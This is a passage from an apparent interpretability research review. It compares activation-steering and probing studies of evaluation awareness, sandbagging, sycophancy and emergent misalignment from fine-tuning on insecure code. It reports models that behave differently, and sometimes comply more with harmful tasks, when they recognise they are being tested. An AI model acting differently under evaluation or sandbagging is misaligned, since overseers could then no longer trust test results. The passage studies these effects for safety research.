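These null results may have occurred because the pushes were too small. This objection is strong for the sandbagging experiment, where even the largest push changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only about 0.001. A null result from such small pushes doesn't rule out an effect on sandbagging. Nayan and colleagues' multi-layer result strengthens the objection because it shows that the same model can respond to a test-awareness direction.

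The objection is less convincing for the sandbagging study by Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues. There, a sentence suggesting that the model was deployed recovered most of the lost accuracy, so a large effect was possible, but steering produced almost none of it. However, the sentence may have worked through something other than the direction they tested.

Steering harder until behaviour changes wouldn't show how much the direction normally contributes. The steering that worked best for Donnelly and colleagues added a vector 10% as long as a typical activation at each of six layers, and the model's own state may move much less when it recognises a test. Swapping the activations' components along the direction between two prompts, at several layers, would avoid this problem because it uses values the model produces itself. If the swap didn't change behaviour, that would be informative even if stronger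 steering did.

### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Part of the disagreement comes from treating test awareness as one quantity. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and it can recognise or mention a test without changing its behaviour.

Heidari and colleagues had a model rate how strongly another model's text suggested test awareness, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the ratings with probe scores. Across six models and all their layers, the rank correlation stayed below 0.19. In four of the models, the best correlation for a random direction was higher than the probe's best. But adding the probe direction during text generation raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points in the models they steered.

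The low correlations are weaker evidence against the probe than they seem, because at least 93.9% of the answers were rated 0. In Qwen3-32B, 5.3% were rated above 0. If each answer counts separately, even a probe that ranked all of these first would have a correlation of only about 0.39. The observed 0.19 is about half that maximum, although random directions reached 0.13. An AUROC for answers that mention testing would have been easier to interpret.

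Donnelly and colleagues had a better label for test recognition, because their model prints a section sign whenever it recognises a test. They tried ten linear probes, 22 scores from a method that translates activations into likely words, and a separate model trained to answer questions about activations. None reliably predicted the sign. All were built using the original model, so they contained no information about what the sign meant.

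*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* splits the usual test-awareness direction into context probes, which represent recognising the situation, and behaviour probes, which represent choosing what to do. In a model fine-tuned to behave differently under test, steering with a context probe made it act more as it does in tests, without a proportional increase in how often it mentioned being tested. Recognition can therefore influence behaviour without passing through the model's written reasoning. Further interventions suggested that mentioning the test then reinforces the change.

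If a model behaves differently on test and deployment prompts, a direction fitted to those prompts can mix recognition of the test with the decision about how to behave. The direction may then have a high effect share because it contains the decision itself, which would be little evidence that recognising the test caused that decision. The remedy is to fit the context direction on prompts where the model behaves the same in both conditions, and then test it where the behaviour differs.

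The behavioural difference can also persist when a model stops mentioning tests. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to use type hints more often when tested. They resampled a Nemotron model's reasoning until it contained no detected mention of being tested, and the model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests than in deployment. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points. A direction that predicts only what the model writes about tests could miss these gaps.

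#### Different tests, different behaviour

Models also seem to distinguish between kinds of test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning that treats a request as a test of ability from reasoning that treats it as a test of the model's limits on harmful requests. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of ability. Inserting such statements into reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test moved compliance in the predicted direction for 10 of 11 insertions, so the statements themselves have some effect.

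As a result, the same reduction in "test awareness" can have opposite effects on compliance. Suppose 40 of 100 answers mention a test, 20 a test of ability and 20 a test of safety. Steering that removes every mention of either kind halves the measured awareness, but compliance would probably fall if the ability mentions were removed and rise if the safety mentions were removed.

Donnelly and colleagues' model fits this distinction. When a system prompt identified it as one of the models that use the section sign, it printed the sign on 99.7% of questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU but on only 5.0% of harmful requests from HarmBench. The model mostly recognises exam questions, so a probe for safety tests could fail on this label and still detect safety tests.

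Nayan and colleagues found that telling models a harmful request was real lowered compliance by an average of 5.8 points across 35 models, and telling them a grader would assess the answer lowered it by 4.8. A single axis from deployment to test can't easily explain why both statements lowered compliance. When they compared six measures of test awareness and its effects across models, only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. Models that were better at recognising test transcripts were less affected by how a harmful request was framed (rank correlation −0.79). This ability was almost uncorrelated with how well a probe worked on the models' activations (−0.11).

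Even the sign of the effect depends on the model. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that steering the reasoning model QwQ towards test awareness raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 36.2% to 56.3% when the tasks were worded as real. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, however, suppressing test awareness made Qwen3 more harmful. An effect share for test awareness therefore needs to specify the model, the kind of test and the behaviour.

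### Sycophancy or agreement in general

A sycophancy direction usually comes from comparing answers that agree with the user with answers that disagree, so it could represent agreement of any kind. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested this by giving Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of each topic. For example, the user says in one conversation that cats are better than dogs, and in another that dogs are better. A model that agrees with both is probably deferring to the user. On factual topics such as the shape of the Earth, agreeing with the correct side is just accurate.

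Buchan calculated the difference of means between disagreeing and agreeing answers at layer 8 and added twice this vector while the model wrote. On seven topics where the model had usually agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89% from an average of 93%. Agreement with correct factual statements fell by 14% from an average of 96%.

The direction also made the model less willing to say that the Earth is round, so it is not specific to sycophancy. A test using only false statements would have missed this, because the model already agreed with those less than 6% of the time. But the direction didn't reduce all agreement equally. On a subset of the topics, it produced a gap of 75 percentage points between the two kinds of reduction, compared with 7 for a random direction.

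The similar starting rates don't entirely rule out a simple ceiling or floor effect, though Buchan argues that they do. The drop in agreement was six times as large on the sycophantic topics as on the correct facts when measured as a percentage reduction, but only about three times as large in log odds (about 4.8 against 1.6). This calculation uses averages, and it can't distinguish a model that is almost certain to agree from one that happened to agree in all 20 trials. The model could be much further from changing its answer about the Earth than about cats, even with nearly the same observed agreement.

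#### Distinct subspaces with equal projections

Buchan also compared the activations behind the two kinds of agreement. Their leading subspaces had a similarity of 0.15 on a scale where 1 means identical, while random splits of the same activations gave 0.32. The smallest principal angle was 24° and most of the others were between 65° and 89°. But the steering direction projected almost equally onto the two subspaces, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97.

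Buchan concludes that the model represents sycophantic and factual agreement differently, but that this steering direction can't make use of the distinction. The first claim is uncertain because the two sets of activations also concern different topics. The real split separates answers about cats from answers about the Earth, while a random split mixes them, so some of the extra distance may reflect topic. A better baseline would randomly assign whole topics to each half.

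The effect of a small push along the direction depends on the output gradient, not on how much of the direction lies in either subspace, which makes the equal projections less puzzling. The model's output can be more sensitive to the same push in one context than in another, and measuring the geometry of the activations alone won't reveal that difference.

The sycophancy also depended on the prompt, appearing only when Buchan told the model it was a friend having a casual conversation. Without any steering, agreement on the sycophantic topics was 93% with that prompt and 5% with a neutral one. At half the original strength, the same vector reduced agreement with correct facts by 3% in the casual setting but by 30% in the neutral one, so a direction that seems fairly harmless in the setting used to find it can do more damage in another.

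These results support calling the vector an agreement direction that has stronger effects on weakly held answers. To isolate sycophancy, a researcher could cross the user's opinion with the correct answer, as the four-cell design crosses tests with format, and look for a direction that tracks the user's opinion whether or not it is correct. The evidence comes from one 8B model, because steering had too little effect on Mistral-7B-Instruct for a useful comparison.

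Geometrically distinct refusal directions can have nearly the same behavioural effect. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that steering along 11 such directions produced similar trade-offs between refusing harmful and harmless requests.

### Emergent misalignment: drift towards or away from a persona

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations even when the prompt stays the same. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, measured how this change relates to a persona direction, the average activation on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws, using both full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that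 are added to them. The rank used in LoRA limits how complex the weight change can be.

The table shows the cosine between the activation drift and the persona direction, the projection share this implies, and the percentage of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code.

| Training method | Cosine | Projection share | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 2.9% | 10.4% |
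| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The cosine ranks the four methods in the same order as their behaviour does, but the projection share doesn't, because squaring removes the sign. Rank-32 LoRA and full fine-tuning have almost the same share, although one moves the model towards the persona and the other moves it away. Reports of a projection share for a single direction should therefore include the sign of u·Δ.

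The behavioural difference persisted when Drake and Eberstadt repeated the training with different random seeds. Across these runs, models trained with rank-32 LoRA gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning. Only LoRA produced appreciable misalignment from this dataset, so the two methods did not reach the same behaviour by opposite routes.

Training on secure code serves as a control. With LoRA, it produced almost no drift along the persona direction, so the positive drift from insecure code depends on the flaws in the code. With full fine-tuning, secure code produced a cosine of about −0.07, the same as the average over four runs with insecure code. The movement away from the persona is therefore a general effect of full fine-tuning in this model, not evidence that the model was resisting the insecure code.

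Drake and Eberstadt took the persona direction from the misaligned answers of LoRA-trained models, so the comparison is partly circular, which could raise the cosine for LoRA. That wouldn't explain why LoRA training on secure code scored near zero. The link between rank and misalignment also appeared only in the 32B model, as the 7B and 14B models produced few misaligned answers at any rank.

#### Evidence from interventions

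Full fine-tuning on other data does cause misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the 32B model on bad medical advice, about 21% of its answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own persona direction from a band of layers reduced this to 9.8%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. More than half of the misalignment therefore depended on the removed component. This fraction comes from an ablation, so it isn't an effect share.

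Removing the persona direction found with insecure code didn't have this effect on the medical model. After whitening, that direction had a cosine of only 0.27 with the medical direction, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 between code directions from different training runs. For the directions from financial advice and extreme sports, whitening reduced the cosine from 0.57 to 0.04. Much of the apparent similarity between misalignment directions may therefore come from axes along which all activations vary a lot.

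A measure based on sensitivity ordered the datasets better. Drake and Eberstadt calculated how fast the training loss changed along each persona direction after full fine-tuning. The slopes were 0.004 for insecure code, 0.106 for extreme sports, 0.130 for financial advice and 0.150 for medical advice. The rates of misaligned answers followed the same order, at 0.1%, 6.4%, 13.9% and 21.7%. With four datasets, a perfect match would occur by chance 1 time in 24, so the pattern is promising but not established.

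#### Why steering away during training increased misalignment

Surprisingly, steering a 7B model away from its persona direction while it trained on bad medical advice raised its average rate of misaligned answers across three training runs from 24.2% to 49.7%. With random vectors of the same length, the rate was between 15.5% and 19.4%, so the increase was specific to the persona direction.

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that training compensates for the steering. Suppose the steering subtracts αu from every activation h, so later layers receive h − αu. If the persona component helps the model fit the bad advice, training can offset the subtraction by increasing that component by α. The increase remains when the steering stops.

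They conclude that removing the direction can be counterproductive for openly harmful data. But this experiment subtracted a fixed amount of the direction rather than removing it. If the component is projected out, later layers receive h − (u·h)u, which stays the same however large the component becomes. Increasing the component at that layer then can't reduce the training loss, although the model might still learn to fit the data in another way.

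Other experiments fit this distinction. Nadaf eliminated misalignment by projecting out a persona subspace during training on risky financial advice, which is also openly harmful. When Drake and Eberstadt projected out a single persona direction during LoRA training on insecure code, 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they projected out a random direction. The models and datasets differ, so the decisive test would be to project out the persona direction in the same 7B model while training it on the same medical advice.
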